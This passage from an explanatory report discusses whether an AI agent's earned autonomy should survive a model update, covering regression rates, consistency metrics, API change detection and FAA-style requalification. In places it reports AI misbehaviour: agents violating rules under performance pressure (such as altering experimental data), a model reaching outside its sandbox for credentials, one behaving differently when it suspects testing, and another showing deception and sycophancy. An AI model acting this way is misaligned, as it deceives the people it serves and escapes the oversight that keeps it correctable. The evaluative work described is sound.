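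The prompt mattered as much as the model. The study's other prompt has the model rate how well a passage answers a fixed list of questions and derives the grade from those ratings. With that prompt, the move from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini produced new failures in 11.5% of cases instead of 28%, and average accuracy rose. For the move from Gemini 2.5 to 3.5 Flash, the same prompt raised new failures from 4.8% to 11.5%. So a deployer cannot look up a rate for a pair of models and apply it to its own agent, because the rate also depends on the harness.

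Sheng and Lu tested small open models on code, mathematics and multiple-choice questions. Each of five updates raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 percentage points. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the older versions had solved 43 to 125 problems, and each newer version failed 10 to 17 of those its predecessor had solved.

They also found that on multiple-choice questions, the new failures were often the cases the old model had been least confident about. On HumanEval's coding problems, the old model's confidence predicted new failures little better than guessing. Given one problem that became a failure after the update and one that did not, picking the one with lower confidence was right between 44% and 64% of the time. A deployer that rechecks only the cases the old model was least confident about would therefore miss many new failures in code.

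Changing the harness can also make an agent fail tasks it used to complete. *The Regression Tax* (2026) compared agents with and without libraries of skills, which are reusable instructions for particular kinds of task, while keeping the model the same. Across 18 set-ups, the libraries produced 553 gains and 324 new failures, and every library caused at least two new failures. With one library, OpenAI's Codex agent running GPT-5.4 mini gained 30 spreadsheet tasks and lost 27, so its average score would barely change.

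Some apparent new failures are noise, because agents often get different results when they repeat a task. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 50 tasks under identical conditions and found that the share with varying results ranged from 18% for a GPT model to 46% for Claude Sonnet. In a separate round of 87 tasks that included those 50, the same Sonnet agent's results varied on only 25%, so the amount of noise is itself hard to estimate.

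If an agent succeeds at a task with probability $p$, then the chance that it succeeds on one run and fails on the next, with no change to the agent, is $p(1-p)$. Suppose the agent always succeeds or always fails on 80% of tasks, and succeeds half the time on the other 20%. Then 5% of all tasks will seem to break between the two runs, and another 5% will seem to improve. A deployer should therefore run both versions several times on each case, and compare the old version with itself before comparing it with the new one. Yu and colleagues repeated their Gemini runs and found that average accuracy hardly changed, but individual grades could still have changed in both directions, so part of the 2.3% may be noise.

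### Whether reliability has kept pace with capability

An agent that succeeds at the same 90% of tasks every time is easier to supervise than one that fails a different 10% each day, because the deployer can avoid giving it the tasks it fails. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured this consistency in 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each agent five times on each of 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail, changed data formats and asked each agent how confident it was in its work.

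Their measure of consistent outcomes is

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat{p}_t - 1)^2$$

where $T$ is the number of tasks and $\hat{p}_t$ is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded at task $t$. A task that the agent always completes or always fails contributes 1, and a task that it completes half the time contributes 0. Four successes in five runs give only 0.36.

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, while overall reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on the general ones. The individual components of reliability changed in different ways.

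| Property | What it means | Trend in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The agent gets the same result on a repeat run | Little improvement |
| Calibration | Its stated confidence matches its average success rate | Clear improvement |
| Discrimination | It is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails | Better on airline tasks, flat or worse on general tasks |
| Robustness to faults and new formats | It copes with broken tools and rearranged data | Already near the maximum for most models |
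| Robustness to rewording | It does equally well when the request is phrased differently | Modest gains, with large differences between models |
| Compliance | It keeps to rules such as verifying a customer's identity | Clear improvement |

If an agent's calibration improves but its discrimination does not, the improvement is of limited use for earned autonomy. The agent may correctly estimate that it succeeds on 80% of tasks and still be unable to identify the 20% that a person should check.

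Newer models have been much more consistent, at least on structured work. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. Average success rose from 46% for GPT-5.2 to 58% for GPT-6 Astra, while the estimated chance of succeeding in all 20 runs rose from 12% to 47%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, released between them, that chance was 22%. Because consistency rose much faster than average success, the finding of Rabanser and colleagues, whose newest models were of the GPT-5.5 generation, may no longer hold for the strongest models. In *The "I Don't Know" Filter* (2026), success at calling tools fell by only about 10% by the fifth repeat on most tests, whereas some models in an earlier study had lost almost half by the fourth.

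Smaller models do not always become more consistent when they are updated. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) ran 467 tasks five times each and compared average success with the share of tasks completed all five times. The gap was 14.6 percentage points for GPT-5 mini and 26.3 for its successor, GPT-5.4 mini. The strongest models had gaps of 1.8 to 3.8 points. A deployer that uses small models to save money could upgrade to a newer one and get a less dependable agent.

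### Whether an updated agent stays within its limits

A deployer that stops checking an agent's work relies on the agent to succeed consistently and to reach its targets without breaking rules. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tests for such rule-breaking with 40 scenarios in which an agent has a performance target that it could meet by acting unethically, illegally or unsafely. In one, the agent is preparing a journal submission and can alter experimental data to make the results pass a statistical threshold. Each scenario comes in two forms, one that pressures the agent to meet the target and one that demands it outright. A panel of four AI judges scores how serious any violation was.

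The researchers compared nine newer models with their predecessors. The violation rate fell in five pairs and rose in four, but most of the changes were small enough to be sampling noise. The two clear changes were increases, from 40.0% in Grok 4.1 to 62.8% in Grok 4.20 and from 6.3% in GPT-5.1 to 21.2% in GPT-5.5. Claude Opus's rate fell from 1.3% in version 4.5 to zero in version 4.7.

A model family's past behaviour was still somewhat useful for predicting how its newer version would behave. Claude Opus, GPT and GLM had the three lowest rates of rule-breaking among the older models, and the same three had the lowest rates among the newer ones, in the same order. But a deployer could not have predicted from that ranking that GPT's rate would more than triple. The task affected the rate even more than the version did. The newer models broke the rules in 67% of runs when preparing the journal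 submission, but in only 4.5% when preparing a grant renewal that involved very similar data checks. These rates come from stress tests and do not estimate how often agents misbehave in ordinary work.

Behaviour can improve a lot between versions of the same model. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026). A deployer that judged the new version by the old one's record would have been far too strict about this behaviour. However, Mythos 5.2 also said it suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, which makes the low figure a less certain guide to its behaviour in real use.

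By contrast, GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back in September, fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Its shortcomings included unauthorised behaviour and more deception, according to Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. GPT-6 Astra had ranked second for consistency in the business-task study, and a customer could easily have assumed that the step from 6 to 6.1 was minor. The case suggests that the size of a change in version number is a poor guide to how much retesting is needed.

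### Changes that customers did not choose

Behaviour can also change while the model's name stays the same. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the model became sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their doubts and impulses. Users noticed within days, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that its automated tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and went ahead.

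Later that year, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's responses and went undetected for weeks, according to the company's postmortem, as recounted in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026). At the peak, they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. One cause was a routing error that sent requests to misconfigured servers. Pinning the model version would not have protected a customer, because the problem was in how Anthropic ran the model.

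A vendor that supplies the harness can change it just as quietly. *Your Agent Changed Under the Model Name* (2026), a newsletter summary from High Learning Rate, reports that in July 2026 OpenAI restored the earlier prompt and tool behaviour of Guardian, a review component of Codex, after a new version made it worse. Around the same time, an OpenAI engineer announced that the company had rolled back experiments with how much its models reason. He also said it had reversed an increase in context size (the amount of text a model can take in at once) that had counted more usage against customers than intended. The release notes confirm only the Guardian rollback. A Codex user's track record from those weeks may therefore combine results from several different agents under one model name.

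### Detecting an unannounced change

A customer can check for changes without waiting for its agent to fail. One method uses the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) before it picks one. Some services return the logarithms of the highest of these. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" many times, request one token in reply, and average the log probability of each candidate token. They then compare the averages from two periods:

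$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)}\right|$$

where $n$ is the number of candidate tokens and $\bar{a}_i$ is the average for token $i$ in each period. To see whether the gap could be chance, they shuffle the replies between the two periods many times and count how often the shuffled gap is at least as large.

On 290 altered copies of five open models, the method had an AUC of 0.915. AUC is the probability that a changed model gets a higher score than an unchanged one, so guessing would give 0.5. It doesn't measure the share of changes a customer would catch, which depends on how many false alarms the customer will accept. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. Repeating a set of algebra questions had an AUC of 0.878 and would cost $332.

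The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints, each a single model served by a single provider, for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year, nearly all in open-weight models. No provider they contacted confirmed or described a change. They found no changes at OpenAI in a combined 6.9 years of monitoring across 19 endpoints. By the rule of three, that excludes a rate above about 0.43 per endpoint per year for changes large enough to trigger their strict alarm. This is modest reassurance for customers who pin an OpenAI version.

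Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, a later study, describes a test that needs only the text of the reply. The test uses prompts for which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost equally likely. With the randomness setting at zero, a model begins its reply to most prompts with the same token every time. On these prompts it switches between the two, and a tiny change in the model makes it favour one of them. A customer finds such prompts by sending short inputs three times each and keeping those that get different replies. The customer then sends five of them, three times each, at every check.

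This method reached an AUC of 0.9 for about $2.20 a year, while the best earlier method that used only text scored 0.61 at a similar cost. In live use, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. In one case, the provider's public log showed that it had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different 14-billion-parameter model. The researchers had chosen inexpensive endpoints, so the rate probably overstates the risk for customers of the largest vendors. The method is also harder to use with Anthropic's newest API version, which rejects randomness settings.

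Both methods can detect a single step of extra training in many models, so an alarm is a reason to rerun stored cases, not proof that the agent has become worse. Intermittent faults are harder to catch. If a fault affects 16% of requests, a check of 15 requests would include only two or three bad ones on average. A customer who monitors the model directly would also miss a change like the Guardian rollback, because the changed prompt was in the harness.

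### What carries over to a new version

When an agent's model is replaced, the safest part of its old record to keep is probably how well it copes with tool faults and rearranged data, because most recent models already do this well. However, Rabanser and colleagues tested only a narrow range of disruptions. A model family's standing relative to its rivals is also fairly stable. Results on individual cases can carry over after a small update, as they did between Gemini 3.7 and 3.8 Flash, but a deployer has to run the new version to learn whether the update was small.

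How often an agent breaks rules and how often it succeeds on every attempt are poor candidates for carrying over to a new model. Both rates changed by a factor of three or more between some older and newer models, and rule-breaking changed that much in both directions. A prompt that suited the old version may not suit the new one. Improvements are common enough that the old record can be too pessimistic as well as too generous, so discarding it is not always as cautious as it seems.

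A precise limit on the failure rate does not carry over to the new version without new evidence. Suppose the old version's record ruled out a failure rate above 0.1%. To keep a limit close to that, the deployer must show that new failures are also rarer than about one in 1,000. None of these studies comes near that precision, which by the same formula as before takes 2,995 cases without a new failure, as many as the original record required. The deployer can save time only by running those cases faster than live work supplies them, or by knowing which of them the update could not have affected.

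## Rebuilding the record from scratch

Under a full reset, the updated agent has to earn each level of autonomy again, so the deployer does not have to judge how similar the two model versions are. The deployer keeps its stored cases, its definitions of a correct outcome and its trained reviewers, which makes the process easier to organise the second time, but it still takes as many cases.

### The stages of a full reset

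*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed protocol for work that people and agents share, has modes that suit a reset. The agent starts in shadow mode, then moves to a trial mode in which people review every result. After that, under the protocol's example policy, people still review all critical work, and the depth of other reviews depends on the agent's stated confidence. A person reviews the whole result if confidence is below 0.70 and spot-checks it between 0.70 and 0.85. Above 0.85, the deployer may sample results or skip review. An update also puts those thresholds in doubt, because the same stated confidence may correspond to a different accuracy in the new model.

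A deployer with 40 cases a day that wants to rule out a failure rate of 0.1% could arrange the stages like this:

| Stage | What the agent may do | What staff review | Exit test | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Propose actions only | Every proposal | 299 clean cases, enough to rule out a 1% failure rate | 7.5 days |
| Approval | Act once a person has approved | Every case | 2,696 more clean cases, for a total of 2,995 | 67 days |
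| Sampled review | Act alone | One case in ten, picked at random | 299 clean cases in the sample | 75 days |
| Full autonomy | Act alone within its permissions | Complaints, alarms and occasional samples | None | The rest of the version's life |

With no failures, an agent takes about 150 days of a 180-day version life to regain full autonomy. It loses less autonomy than the 150 days imply, because it does nine-tenths of its work unreviewed in the second half of that period, and shadow mode causes no loss if the old version keeps working meanwhile. Sampled review checks whether the agent behaves as well when nobody approves its actions beforehand. If staff find a failure at that stage, the agent should go back to needing approval.

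An agent can easily pass an exit test based on approvals alone, even when its outputs need correction. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives the example of a reviewer who approves every database query, but only after correcting its time window. The approval rate is 100%, but the agent would repeat the error whenever it worked alone. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) therefore tracks the share of outputs that needed correction. It measures this share in separate batches so that one good run cannot count twice, and requires a person to authorise each promotion.

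Jarmak also wants the log to include proposals that people rejected or never answered, and failures that were discovered later. She found one published threshold for promotion, which is that people approve about 95% of proposals without changes, but she found no measurements to support it. An agent that met that threshold while handling 40 cases a day would still need about two corrections a day.

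Some schemes require a minimum number of periods as well as cases. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that include AI, recommends at least three work cycles before the first promotion, five more before the second and eight more before the third. If a cycle is a two-week sprint, an agent that is fully reset needs at least 32 weeks to earn all three promotions again, however many cases it handles. A model version with a 180-day life would be retired before then. A minimum period can catch problems that appear only at the end of a month or quarter, but a deployer that sets one should check it against the vendor's retirement dates.

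Jarmak would have the agent earn autonomy separately for each class of action, because hundreds of clean service restarts are no evidence that it can safely change passwords and keys. She would keep some classes at the approval stage permanently, because their failures are too rare to test for and too damaging to risk.

### The case that a rating should not survive a model swap

The most thorough argument for resetting comes from Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*. They consider an open market where someone must decide whether to give a task to an agent known only by its rating. They describe an agent as an assembly of replaceable parts, including the model, prompts, tools and memory, and a change to any of them may change its behaviour. Because the rating attaches to the agent's name, an operator can earn a good rating with one model, swap in another and keep the rating,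 which they call "config-swap laundering". This can happen without any intent to defraud, since vendors routinely update models.

Their second argument is that ratings do not discipline AI agents as they do people, who behave well partly because they fear losing a good rating. A driver whose score falls too far, for example, may lose the work. A model's weights do not change when its rating drops, so it learns nothing from the loss, and its operator can delete a badly rated agent and start an identical one in seconds. Hu and colleagues compare rating such an agent to giving a credit score to a person with dissociative identity disorder, where one name may cover several discontinuous identities.

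They propose to cryptographically bind an agent's identity to its configuration, so that any change of model, prompt, tools or memory triggers a new evaluation and resets the agent's reputation. They also think reputation is the wrong tool for agents altogether, and would rather limit what agents can do, monitor them as they act and stop them automatically when they deviate. They want researchers to ask "what constraints make reputation unnecessary".

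They answer several objections. One is that companies have reputations without having bodies. They reply that people stand behind a company and lose money, jobs or liberty when it misbehaves. Another is that the operator should answer for the agent. They concede that this works for today's services, whose operators are identifiable, but expect it to fail as agents delegate to other agents, and to fail completely for agents that nobody owns. They say product reviews work because a product stays materially the same and its manufacturer is liable for defects.

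Other objections appeal to technical progress. Hu and colleagues reply that even if models are becoming safer and more stable, those properties must be shown again for each new configuration. If future models learn continuously and so remember their punishments, their behaviour will also keep shifting, which makes the old record a worse guide. Human character changes too, but nobody can copy a person, restore an earlier state of them or silently replace them under the same name.

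The reply about companies weakens their own case about punishment. An agent with a known operator also has people behind it who lose money when its rating falls. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) models this loss as one of both the agent's score and the depth of the record behind it when misconduct forces the agent to take a new identity. The prospect of that loss can deter whoever profits from the agent, even if it doesn't deter the AI model itself.

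### Reputation as punishment and the record as evidence

A deployer deciding how much autonomy to give its own updated agent wants to predict failures, not punish them. The agent's record can help with this even if the agent doesn't care about it, just as engineers can estimate a light bulb's lifetime from tests on similar bulbs. But the cases in the log must be similar enough to the cases the agent will face.

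Hu and colleagues call this use of a record "reputation-as-reliance" and consider it degraded but not impossible, unlike reputation based on an agent's inner commitments. Most of the causes of the degradation they list are weaker inside one company. The deployer can pin the model version, and it writes the log itself, so outsiders cannot pad it with fake reviews. Frozen weights make punishment pointless, but they help prediction because the agent does not drift with experience as a person might. Hu and colleagues also discuss an earlier experiment in which a reputation system for agents worked, and they attribute its success to persistent identities, stable configurations and the absence of manipulation. A deployer with a pinned model comes fairly close to those conditions until it updates the model.

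One of their points does apply here. If a model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested, its log misrepresents its unreviewed work. Adding more cases of the same kind does not correct this, and neither does a full reset, because the new record would have the same bias.

Their preference for external limits has merit, because limits in the harness survive a model swap. But a cap on refunds does not show whether a refund below the cap was deserved, so the deployer still needs evidence about the quality of permitted actions. Limits can also fail. Jarmak built a queue to hold certain actions for human approval, but an audit found that some scripts bypassed it when a required component was missing.

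So the argument supports a reset only to the extent that the new version might be worse than the old. Statisticians have worked on how to express that doubt. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, note that engineers have long used the failure history of older hardware to assess its replacement, and that software makes this harder. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, give a formula, which they apply to driverless cars. Where the lowest failure rate physically possible is close to zero, the confidence that the new version fails at a rate below $p$ is at least

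$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)^{n_A+n_B}(\phi+\theta-1)}{(1-\epsilon)^{n_A+n_B}(\phi+\theta-1) + (1-p)^{n_A+n_B}(1-\theta) + (1-p)^{n_B}(1-\phi)}$$

Here $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of failure-free cases for the old and new versions. Before any testing, the assessor believes with probability $\theta$ that the old version's failure rate is at most $\epsilon$, a target much stricter than $p$, and with probability $\phi$ that the new version is no worse than the old. The formula gives the most pessimistic answer consistent with those beliefs and requires $\phi$ to exceed $1-\theta$.

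The last term in the denominator covers the possibility that the old version was almost perfect and the new one is bad. It contains $n_B$ but not $n_A$, so old cases don't reduce it, and only new cases or a better reason to trust the update can.

In the driverless-car example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a fatality. That is enough to show with 95% confidence that it is as safe as human drivers, given a 90% prior belief that it is a hundred times safer. The new version needs no further miles if the assessor is certain that it is no worse than the old one. It needs about 19 million if the assessor is 99% certain, and about 170 million at 80%.

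The next table applies the formula to an agent with 2,995 clean cases under its old model and a target failure rate of 0.1%. It assumes a 90% prior belief that the old version fails at most once in 100,000 cases, and a required confidence of 95% in the new version.

| Belief that the new version is no worse | New clean cases needed | Time at 40 cases a day |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0 | None |
| 95% | 239 | 6 days |
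| 90% | 953 | 24 days |
| 80% | 1,764 | 44 days |
| 56% | 2,990 | 75 days |

The 56% row comes from the stress tests on nine pairs of models, in which rule-breaking fell in five of the nine updates. A deployer with no better evidence than that would need almost as many cases as the 2,995 needed after a full reset. The comparison is rough, because many of those changes may have been noise and the 2,995 comes from a method that uses no prior beliefs. Still, it suggests that a full reset is about right when the deployer knows little about the update, and wasteful when the deployer has good evidence that the new version is no worse.

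Oddly, if the deployer held the same 90% prior belief directly about the new version, 755 clean cases would be enough with no old record, fewer than the table requires at 90% or below. Zhao and colleagues caution against therefore forgetting the old version and assessing the new one from scratch. They argue that discarding knowledge may be unwise, and that the low figure depends on a strong belief that the assessor had grounds to hold about the old version but may not have grounds to hold about the new one. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) extends the approach to vehicles whose operating conditions change, such as from winter to summer.

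### Schemes that keep, reset or share out the record

Agent ratings are being tested on Ethereum, a public blockchain. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed shared registries through which agents belonging to strangers could find and assess each other. In a later version of the specification, Ethereum's *ERC 8004*, clients score an agent from 0 to 100, and the registry records each score under the agent's permanent number. The owner can edit the file that describes the agent at any time without affecting these scores.

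*The Shape-Shifting Agent* (Antoine, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of what could follow. A team hires a highly rated agent to audit code at $2,000 an audit. Three weeks later the owner switches the agent to a cheaper model, but its rating stays the same, and the team finds out only when the agent misses a serious bug. Antoine writes for a company that sells blockchain monitoring, but the rules do allow this scenario.

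Public ratings have a more basic weakness as evidence, which is that they are cheap to fake. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found that a single feedback record is enough to fabricate an agent's reputation, for between $0.0027 and $0.055 depending on the blockchain. It also found widespread manipulation through networks of fake identities. In such a market, the warnings of Hu and colleagues apply almost in full, and a stranger's rating deserves little weight even if the model never changes.

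One response is to delay changes. Cyberpaisa's *ERC-8172* proposes an optional waiting period before a new description file takes effect, so that clients have time to react. In Antoine's example, the wait is about 300 blocks, or one hour, which would give clients time to pause the agent but not to test it. The proposal sets no minimum wait and doesn't change the agent's rating. It also covers only changes to the file's address, so clients get no warning if an owner switches the model behind the same address.

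*ERC-8259*, a draft for a similar registry, puts a hash of the model into the agent's identity. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if the file does. In the discussion, one commenter suggested that each model should start its reputation "from scratch". The proposer replied with three options: an identity whose model can never change, a chain of linked versions in which each inherits part of the previous reputation, and a new identity after a major change. He did not say how large the inherited part should be. Another participant, who runs a rating service, proposed attaching a confidence level to each score, since 400 points from one observation mean less than 400 points from 200 observations. That suggests a more careful form of inheritance, in which an updated agent keeps its score but with lower confidence until new cases arrive.

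Hashing a model also requires access to its weights. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) describes an agent that proves at start-up that it is running its registered configuration, which may include the model weights, prompt template and tool permissions. Customers of Anthropic or OpenAI do not have the weights, so at best they can record the pinned version name and hashes of their own prompts and settings.

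In another design, a person decides when an agent's trust score restarts. The agent's identity contains the model family, the agent's role and a major version number, and the score returns to 0.5 only when someone raises that number. A new role, wider authority or much looser constraints would justify a restart, while revised prompts and updated memory files would not. The score never carries over in part, because nobody has an objective way to choose the fraction. But since the identity contains only the model's family, moving from one Claude version to the next leaves the score in place unless someone raises the agent's major version number. A score that starts at 0.5 can also recover too fast. If it is the average of a distribution that starts by treating every success rate as equally likely, 30 cases without a failure raise it to 0.97, although they rule out only failure rates above about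 9.5%.

Researchers disagree about what should happen by default when a model is upgraded. In *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026), the earlier evidence expires when the version changes, and the agent must be validated again. In *Soei* (2026), a framework for coding agents, the agent keeps its autonomy level unless repeat tests or live results show that a measure has crossed its threshold. The second rule takes less work, but it puts the burden of proof on whoever suspects a problem, and it misses failures that the tests do not measure.

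### How people respond to resets

A full reset brings back human approval of every case, and people are bad at reviewing many requests in a row. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. If reviewers caught every failure, 2,995 clean cases would rule out failure rates above 0.1%. If they catch 13.6% of failures, the same number of apparently clean cases rules out only rates above about 0.7%, and if they catch 5%, only rates above 2%.

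A company's own staff may do better than those testers, because the testers were not working on their own projects and Anthropic was making the case for an automated check that it sells. Users of Anthropic's Claude Code seem to look harder at larger decisions, rejecting 39% of the plans it presents compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A deployer could ask reviewers to judge whole cases where possible, and slip in known errors to measure how many they catch. Jarmak suggests asking reviewers to predict which resources an action will affect, and how they would undo it, before they see the answer.

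Resets also give teams a reason to skip upgrades. At five minutes a case, 2,995 reviews take about 250 hours, and a team that keeps the old version avoids them all. RNWY's *AI Agent Metadata on IPFS* calls this the "v2 penalty". RNWY sells a service that tracks agents' histories, and its claim that an update erases an agent's reputation conflicts with the ERC-8004 specification, which keeps feedback under the same agent number. The worry about incentives is still reasonable. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.2 reached outside its sandbox far less often than Mythos 5, yet under a strict reset, a team that upgraded would lose its agent's autonomy while a team that stayed on Mythos 5 would keep it. The deployer can reduce this penalty by putting an end date on every grant of autonomy, so that an old version's record expires too.

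The third response is to call a change minor. The person who classifies it often runs the agent and wants to keep it working, and can use a small step in the vendor's version number as an excuse. An automatic trigger removes that discretion but fires too often. If the hash includes the agent's memory, saving a note after one task erases the agent's record before the next. Hu and colleagues call this the granularity problem and leave it open.

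A deployer can largely decide before an update arrives which changes will reset an agent's record. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) recommends that any claim about reliability identify the version it covers and the changes that would require a new assessment. The deployer might list every new model version and every new permission as grounds for a reset, and exempt changes that only restrict the agent. Somebody outside the agent's team should decide any case the list does not cover. Revised prompts are the hardest to classify because the deployer cannot tell which ones matter without testing them.

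## How pilots are requalified when an aircraft type changes

Airlines face a similar problem when a manufacturer brings out a new version of an aircraft. Their pilots are qualified on the old version, and the new one may have different engines, displays or software. Repeating the whole course for every version would waste time and money, but a pilot who relied on the old course alone could miss something dangerous. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore grades the difference between the two versions and requires training and checks to match. This is a form of delta requalification, with written rules on which changes need a test and how large a change must be before pilots lose credit for their earlier training.

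The FAA's current guidance is *Flight Standardization Board Evaluations* (2025), also called Advisory Circular 120-53C. It replaced 120-53B in September 2025 and includes changes that respond to a law Congress passed after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The circular is not itself binding, and a manufacturer may propose another way to comply with the underlying regulations.

### Type ratings and the board that sets them

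A type rating is an endorsement on a pilot's certificate for one make and type of aircraft. US rules require one for anyone who commands a large aircraft, a jet, or certain other aircraft. A "type" includes modifications that do not change how the aircraft handles or flies, so a pilot's rating remains valid through many changes. The rating never expires, but airline pilots must also pass regular checks and stay in practice.

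A Flight Standardization Board, a group of FAA staff, decides whether a new or modified aircraft needs its own type rating and how much training its pilots need. The chair, usually an operations inspector assigned to the aircraft's certification, chooses the other members to suit the project. They may include inspectors, FAA test pilots and technical advisers such as human-factors specialists. Pilots from outside the FAA can fly in the board's tests but do not become members.

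The board works out what pilots must know and practise to fly the aircraft, while another part of the FAA judges whether the aircraft meets airworthiness standards. This division of labour played a part in the 737 MAX case.

### Tables of differences

The manufacturer begins by naming a base aircraft, which pilots already know, and a candidate aircraft to compare with it. It then lists the differences that could affect safety or what a pilot needs to know or do. One table covers the aircraft's design, including its systems, and another covers manoeuvres. For each difference, the manufacturer records whether it changes the aircraft's flight characteristics or the pilots' procedures, and proposes a level from A to E for training and another for checking. These rows are adapted from the FAA's sample tables:

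| Difference | Changes flight characteristics | Changes procedures | Training level | Checking level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance bars on the display start at 12° instead of 8° | No | No | A | A |
| New audio system | No | Yes | B | A |
| Pilots tune the radios through a management unit | No | Yes | C | A |
| Pilots may use automatic throttle for a normal take-off | No | Yes | C | C |
| Speedbrake has variable positions | Yes | Yes | D | D |

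The board checks the proposed levels and copies the highest ones into a summary table with one entry for each pair of aircraft. One demanding difference can therefore set the level for the whole aircraft, even if the others are trivial. An entry of C/B means level C training and a level B check.

### What each level requires

| Level | Kind of difference | Minimum training | Check afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
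| A | Minor, and obvious once pointed out | Reading a bulletin or manual revision | None at the time |
| B | Systems work in similar ways but need explaining | A lecture, video or computer course | A test on the system or task |
| C | Individual systems or tasks need practice | A device that simulates the system | A check on a similar device |
| D | Pilots must combine several skills in real time | A device that can simulate flight manoeuvres | A check of the relevant manoeuvres |
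| E | Large differences across whole tasks, usually in handling | A high-grade full flight simulator or the aircraft | A full proficiency check |

Up to level D, a new version approved under the same type certificate (the FAA's approval of a design) keeps the same type rating. If the new aircraft has a separate certificate, pilots need a separate rating, but the FAA may treat the two ratings as "common". A pilot who is current on the first aircraft can then earn the second rating through differences training and a shortened check. At level E, the aircraft normally gets its own type rating, although certain systems, such as head-up displays, may require level E training without a new rating.

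The Air Carrier Training Aviation Rulemaking Committee, which advises the FAA, criticised these definitions in *Flight Standardization Board Training Differences & Device Levels Requirements* (2021). It objected that levels A and B describe a teaching method, while C and D describe a training device. It proposed defining each level by what the pilot must master, from basic knowledge at A to complex skills at E.

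The committee also wanted to drop the condition that level A applies only where forgetting the information would do no harm. It pointed out that a new limit in the flight manual can be very important and still easy to learn by reading. The FAA kept both the devices and the condition in 2025. The condition has some merit, because level A involves no immediate check and an important change could otherwise go through without one.

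### How tests assign a level

The board's test pilots know the base aircraft but have had no training on the candidate. In the first test, T1, they fly a check in the base aircraft to establish how well they normally perform, then a check in the candidate that covers the differences. If they meet the criteria that the FAA and the manufacturer agreed on beforehand, the difference is level A or B.

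A manufacturer that expects a higher level can skip T1 and start with T2, which compares how the two aircraft handle. The pilots fly selected normal and emergency manoeuvres in the base aircraft and then in the candidate, still without training. Failure at T2 puts the candidate at level E.

If the pilots pass T2, they take the manufacturer's proposed differences training and then T3. T3 starts with a check, followed by flights under realistic conditions, including typical weather, routes and air traffic control. The FAA adds these flights because a check samples a pilot's skill only "in a limited and highly structured environment". A pass at T3 sets level B, C or D. After a failure, the manufacturer may revise the training and repeat the test with different pilots, but repeated failures at level D can lead to level E.

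Three other tests have narrower uses. T4 determines whether pilots can practise certain procedures less often, and T5 tests the full course for an aircraft at level E. T6 determines whether take-offs and landings in one aircraft count towards a pilot's recent experience in another. For T6, pilots manually fly at least three take-offs and landings in the candidate aircraft without having trained on it.

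The rules make it hard for a manufacturer to keep testing until it gets the level it wants. If an aircraft fails T3 at level D, the manufacturer can retest at D or move up to E, but it cannot drop to C unless it makes a new proposal after something material has changed, such as the design or the training methods. Even at level E, pilots moving from the base aircraft may qualify for a shorter course if the manufacturer can use the T2 results to show that the two aircraft have a lot in common.

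The board can set level A or B by analysis, without test flights, if a change does not affect handling and makes no significant difference to systems or procedures. Typical examples are a higher maximum weight or the conversion of a passenger aircraft to carry cargo. The FAA's *Guidance for Conducting and Use of Flight Standardization Board Evaluations* (120-53B, 2016) listed "avionics upgrades" among its examples. The 2025 version says "minor avionics upgrades", which makes it harder for manufacturers to treat new cockpit electronics as routine.

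### The duties of manufacturer, regulator and airline

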